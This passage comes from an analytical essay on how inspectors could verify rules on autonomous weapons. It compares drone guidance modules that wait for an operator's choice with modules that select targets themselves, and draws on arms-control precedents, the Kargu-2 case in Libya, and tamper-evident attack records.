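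France and Portugal, which were much happier with the text, also reminded colleagues that it wasn't a treaty. On 3 September the chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. He explained that some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of that day. Austria said afterwards that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

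The report recommended that the treaty's review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate wouldn't solve anything. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China wanted a new mandate that others could accept, and neither called for a treaty at the meeting.

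The group's mandate was to formulate the elements without prejudging what kind of instrument they would go into, so they could still become a protocol that binds the states that join it, or a set of political commitments. Paragraph 25 can also change, since the chair called it a working characterisation throughout and its subparagraph (c) allows later modification.

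## What an inspector could see in hardware, code and tests

If states ever turn paragraph 25 into binding rules, somebody will have to check weapons against them. Suppose an inspector receives two guidance modules for small drones, with the same camera and processor. One, the waiting module, follows nothing until an operator clicks on a vehicle. The other, the choosing module, also accepts clicks but can pick a vehicle itself if nobody clicks. Both contain a detector, which the waiting module uses to draw boxes around vehicles so that they are easier to click. As in the beach app, the two programs may differ only in the line that sets the seed.

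Paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, so the inspector needs to know before any attack whether a module can choose a target. After an attack, investigators would also want to know whether it chose one.

### Camera, processor and data link

Hardware limits what software can do. Walleye's electronics could only follow an edge in brightness, so an engineer who took one apart could have confirmed that it couldn't search for bridges. Inspecting the hardware rarely allows the same conclusion about modern modules, and the inspector's two look identical inside and out. A processor fast enough for a good tracker can usually run a detector too, and FLIR sells both on one computer.

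An inspector can learn more from a drone's sensors, especially if one is missing. STM has fitted its Kargu strike drone with a payload that detects radio transmitters. Without such a sensor, a Kargu can't home in on a radio signal, whatever software it runs. An inspector could look for the payload, but finding it wouldn't show whether a person or the drone picks among several transmitters.

An inspector can also see whether a system has a data link. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that if a system has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, it is reasonable to infer that its makers intend it to operate autonomously. A system with a cockpit or a link may still be intended to operate autonomously. The inference works better for vehicles than for missiles, since the Javelin missile has neither and its gunner still chooses the target.

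An inspector could also measure how much data the link can carry. If it is too slow for a usable picture, no operator can click on a lorry during the flight, so the machine must make any choice of target after launch. This measurement would not distinguish the two modules here, because the one that can choose targets itself also accepts clicks, so both have a good video link.

### Stored models, code and settings

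The inspector would look in the module's memory for the file that holds a detector's trained numbers and its list of class names. If the list includes "lorry" and "person", the developers probably meant the detector to recognise lorries and people. Reading the numbers would not show whether the names are accurate or what else scores highly, so the inspector would have to run the detector on test pictures.

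Both modules contain the same detector file, so an inspector can't use it to tell which one waits for a human to designate a target. A module without a detector may also select targets itself, because a simple rule such as "follow the hottest moving object" needs no trained model and can determine which vehicle a drone attacks.

The two modules clearly differ in their source code. A programmer could trace every route by which a box reaches the tracker. In the choosing module, one of these routes starts with the detector's highest score, and finding it is good evidence that the module can choose. Failing to find such a route is much weaker evidence that a module cannot choose. Gubrud points out that even clearly written and well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure or encrypt it. The inspector would also have to confirm that the code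 being inspected is the code in the module, for example by rebuilding the program and comparing the result with the stored file.

Sometimes the only difference between human-designated tracking and machine target selection is one setting, such as "confirm before attack: yes". Its value shows which mode the module was in during the inspection, but the owner may be able to change it in seconds. The setting's existence is more informative than its value, because it suggests that the developers also wrote a mode without confirmation.

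In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack by itself. He expects armed forces to reject software inspection as much too intrusive. He adds that even if they allowed an inspection and it found no code for autonomous attack, the owner could quickly upload a version that had it.

That conclusion seems right about proving that a function is absent. Inspectors could still find a function that is present, particularly if the maker advertises it or the owner hasn't tried to remove it.

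### The screen, the logs and a test without a click

An inspector can see from the operator's screen whether the operator is asked to mark a vehicle, press "yes" to a proposed one, or only press "stop" if they object. The inspector can also check whether the picture is clear enough to tell a lorry from a bus. But the screen alone can't show whether the guidance software waits for the operator to press the button.

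Logs can show what happened on past flights. If a log records only when and where in the picture tracking began, an inspector can't tell whether an operator clicked on the target or the software detected it. A log that also records the source of that starting point would show which happened, if the log survives the impact and the inspector trusts the owner's software that wrote it.

A test can provide firmer evidence. The inspector fits a module to an unarmed drone and flies it over the road with the tank, the two lorries and the bus, while nobody touches the screen. If the drone starts to follow one of the lorries, the module can choose a target itself.

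The inspector learns less if the drone ignores the vehicles, because it may still have a module that can choose targets. That module may be set to wait for an operator's click, or to choose only after the drone loses its link, only inside a certain area, or only among vehicles that weren't on this road. The inspector should therefore repeat the test with the link cut, with different vehicles and in different places.

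Repeating test flights helps only with behaviour that varies by chance. If a module chose a target in 1 per cent of flights, the probability of seeing no choice in 300 flights would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 flights without a choice, the inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent under those conditions. But a module that can choose targets and is set to wait would also pass all 300 flights, and could then choose a target on the first flight after somebody changed the setting.

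Inspectors might learn more from developers' own tests. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under full autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide activity on that scale. This argument is convincing for a large weapon meant to attack ships or aircraft, but less convincing for a cheap drone module, which a small company can test in a field.

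### Small changes and how to find them

Some changes could move a module from tracking a target that a person chose towards selecting targets itself, without changing how the module looks. The table gives rough estimates for a typical module that already has a detector. The last row is for comparison.

| Change | What it needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The seed comes from the detector's best match instead of a click | New code, or only a setting if the module has both modes | A test in which nobody clicks, or the source code |
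| After losing the marked lorry, the tracker searches for longer and over a wider area | Usually a setting; new code if the tracker can't yet search for a lost target | A test that hides the marked lorry and brings out a similar one |
| A designation stays valid for 2 minutes instead of 10 seconds | A setting | The settings, or a test that hides the lorry for more than 10 seconds |
| A closed group of six listed vehicles becomes an open group of "vehicles like these" | New code, or a setting if the software supports both, as SAM 3 does | A test in which a seventh vehicle arrives after the operator has finished |
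| The operator no longer has to confirm an attack and can only veto it | A setting or a little new code | The operator's screen, or a test in which the operator ignores a proposal |
| The drone can also home in on radio transmitters | New hardware and new code | A look at the drone |

None of the first five changes needs new hardware if the processor is fast enough. Each needs a different test, and an inspector who tested only whether the system acts without a click would miss several of them. A tracker that searches for 2 minutes after losing its target passes that test because it does nothing until somebody clicks. After the click, though, it may lose the marked target and attack a lorry that nobody marked.

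Confirmation and veto differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, though the screen may show the same box and the same countdown for both. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones that each propose a target in the same 10 seconds. If judging a target takes 2 seconds, the operator can judge only five. At most five attacks go ahead if each needs confirmation, whereas under a veto the 15 that nobody has judged go ahead as well. If jamming cuts the link under a veto, all 20 attacks go ahead.

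### Differences that inspectors could see in bombers and missiles

Arms control has dealt with similar-looking machines before. An air force may use the same basic aircraft for bombing and for other work. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II* reproduces the rules the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1979 for counting heavy bombers. Under an agreed statement to the treaty, an aircraft of a heavy bomber type didn't count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it couldn't perform a heavy bomber's mission.

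The difference had to be visible to the other side and affect what the aircraft could do. A missing bomb bay might qualify, but a different coat of paint wouldn't. The difference that affects what the two modules can do is in their software, where nobody can see it from outside.

A treaty could require designers to create a visible difference. For example, it could limit waiting modules to processors too weak to run a detector. But a weak processor also limits the tracker, so the drone might lose the marked lorry more often and hit something else. The rule would make modules easier to inspect but could put people near the target at greater risk.

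START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, used measurements to define a new type of ballistic missile. According to the treaty's definitions, hosted by FAS, a missile counted as a new type if, among other possible differences, its launch weight differed by at least 10 per cent from that of every type already declared, or its first-stage diameter by at least 5 per cent. Software has no comparable measurement. Developers might rewrite half of a module's code without affecting who chooses the target, or change who chooses it by editing a single line.

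Two other rules in START I may be more useful for software, because they didn't require every weapon to look different. The treaty often counted weapons by type, so if a side had tested one missile from a mobile launcher, all missiles of that type counted as missiles for mobile launchers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly count every module of a type as able to select targets once anyone had shown one doing so.

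START I also used a presumption for large bombers. If a side had not declared a bomber as heavy, the treaty counted it as heavy when its area exceeded 310 square metres, unless that side could show that it lacked the range and the missiles of a heavy bomber. A similar rule for software would treat any module with both a detector and control of the steering as able to choose targets unless its owner proved otherwise.

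Under both rules, inspectors would not have to prove what a module can do. But the rules would also count the waiting module, and presumably many of the target locks on Ukrainian drones, even though the pilots of those drones do mark their targets. Counting by type has a further weakness, because a company can rename an updated program and call it a new type.

Altmann points for comparison to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the related Vienna Document, under which states exchanged photographs of their weapons and the weight and gun calibre of their tanks. He thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the mountings for bombs or missiles. But by his count around 40 countries already have armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give these up soon. The ban he considers possible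 would allow remote control and forbid autonomous attack, but the same drone could do both.

### What outsiders know about the Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over the Kargu-2 began with one paragraph in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel attributed attacks on convoys and retreating fighters to uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. The attacks came during an offensive by Tripoli government forces, which the prime minister announced on 27 March 2020. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

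The panel cited no source for the sentence about programming, although it cited a confidential source for the next one, on jamming. It listed Turkey as responsible for supplying the drone and included a one-page infographic on the drone in an annex. The main text contains no flight log, recovered software or account of what an operator did.

The wording about connectivity also fits both modules. If an operator marks a lorry and jamming then cuts the link, a waiting module can finish the attack without a connection. Only the word "find" clearly suggests that the drone looked for a target by itself. "Programmed to attack" describes how somebody had prepared the drone and is not evidence that it attacked in that way.

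Experts read the paragraph differently. Rešlová's teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from The Verge on the dispute. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the attack used machine learning to identify targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously, but said we don't necessarily know whether anyone had. Forces also fired artillery and long-range missiles in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties, according to WRVO (2021).

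STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, issued the company's denial and stressed that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said that the armed forces' clear procedure for giving the final order leaves no possibility of such an attack.

Both men had an obvious interest in denying it. Their reported answers are also mostly about how people use the drone, whereas the panel wrote about its programming. The drones may have been able to find targets without a link, as the panel wrote, even if operators chose each target, as the Turkish side said.

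The maker has since advertised more autonomy. STM (2026) announced that on 20 May 2026, in a Turkish military exercise, 20 Kargu drones under a single operator detected and classified targets autonomously and attacked them with live warheads. Güleryüz called it "fully autonomous destruction of targets". But STM also describes the targets as "designated", and doesn't explain whether the operator had marked each one or the organisers had only set them out on the range.

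If STM's description is accurate, a START-style rule that counts by type would now cover every Kargu, including those STM says it has exported to 15 countries. The exercise doesn't establish what the drones in Libya could do six years earlier, since their software may have been quite different. Kallenborn expects the problem to recur, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether someone uses it autonomously or by hand.

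### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to stop trying to prove that a weapon can't choose, and to require proof that a person chose in each attack. They wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers. It works in the following steps:

1. The control station records the video and other data shown to the operator, the operator's commands, codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls.
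2. Software calculates a hash of this record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command to attack.
4. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
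6. If somebody questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

A common hash length is 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so an altered record has practically no chance of matching by accident. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash either, so an enemy who stole the organisation's whole database would learn nothing useful about tactics.

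Altmann's 2024 version lets a state delay handing over a record until it no longer matters to the fighting, probably by some months and not much more than a year. The organisation could choose which attacks to examine at random or in response to suspicions. He suggests watching for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

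Such records would have been far better evidence in the dispute over Libya than anything published, because they could have shown whether an operator had a picture, marked a vehicle and gave a command before the drone attacked.

A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. Before then, someone could have staged the footage or added a click that no operator made. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and hope that several kinds of evidence together will be hard to forge. Altmann wants computer scientists to study possible cheating and countermeasures systematically.

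A genuine click can also be a poor choice, since an operator who presses "yes" to every box still leaves a record of human approval for each target. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with a strict standard that requires the commander to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition. Even the waiting module would fail this standard if the lorry were too blurred to identify and the operator trusted the label on the box.

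The scheme is particularly weak for weapons that lose contact. In the 2013 version, the station sends the hash to the weapon immediately after the attack command, which also proves that the link was working. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves send their data to the station before the attack, though he says the rules for them still need work. Suppose a pilot marks the first lorry and jamming cuts the link 300 metres from it. The record then contains a proper designation but no data on what the tracker followed afterwards. If the drone hit the second lorry, the sealed record would still support the claim that a person had chosen the target.

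Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large armed drone but doubtful for a guidance module that sells for $50 to $100, especially because Gubrud and Altmann's proposal would require the owner to register every weapon and inspectors to check its glass box periodically.

### Operator keys, signed software and later updates

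Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that the operator and commander carry physical keys that are required to use the weapon. A designer could build on this with a separate circuit that keeps the warhead disarmed until a coded signal arrives from the operator's key. An inspector could look for the circuit and test the weapon without the key. The circuit comes close to the observable differences of SALT II, because it is a physical feature that affects what the weapon can do.

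Such a circuit shows that somebody sent a signal, but not which lorry they meant. An operator could send the signal at launch and let the choosing module pick a vehicle later. Requiring the signal just before impact would prevent this, but jamming would then stop the attack, and armies buy terminal guidance mainly so they can attack despite jamming. The signal could instead include a picture of the marked lorry, but that would bring back the re-acquisition problem.

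None of these measures would show an inspector that the owner had changed the software after a visit. Software signing, an ordinary computer security technique, could help. A device that requires signed software runs only programs approved by whoever holds a secret signing key, which can stop a soldier or an enemy from loading anything else. But if the state holds the key, it can approve a version that selects targets itself. If a treaty organisation holds it, an army would need outside permission to correct a fault during a war, which few governments would accept.

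The other technique, attestation, lets an inspector check which program a device is running. A protected chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it, and the inspector compares the result with the hash of a version that experts have examined. An update would show up at the next inspection. The hash would have to cover the detector and the settings too. Otherwise, somebody could change "confirm before attack" from "yes" to "no" without changing the hash. Inspectors would also have to trust the chip, which the inspected state may have bought or built.

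Attestation establishes only that a program has not changed, so experts still have to examine the first version, and states may refuse to allow that. Before the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record a reservation about source code, proprietary technologies and training data sets, according to the United Nations transcript. It added that each state should carry out the legal reviews mentioned in the report in line with its own obligations.

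This is one state's reading, and a later treaty could provide for inspections that the 2026 text doesn't mention. But on Türkiye's reading, outsiders couldn't use the text to demand the code that distinguishes the two modules, or the labelled pictures that show what a developer counted as a military lorry. Gubrud and Altmann's records mostly avoid this objection because a state wouldn't have to reveal its software. The test in which nobody clicks doesn't require the code either, but the state would have to let foreign inspectors fly a working module.
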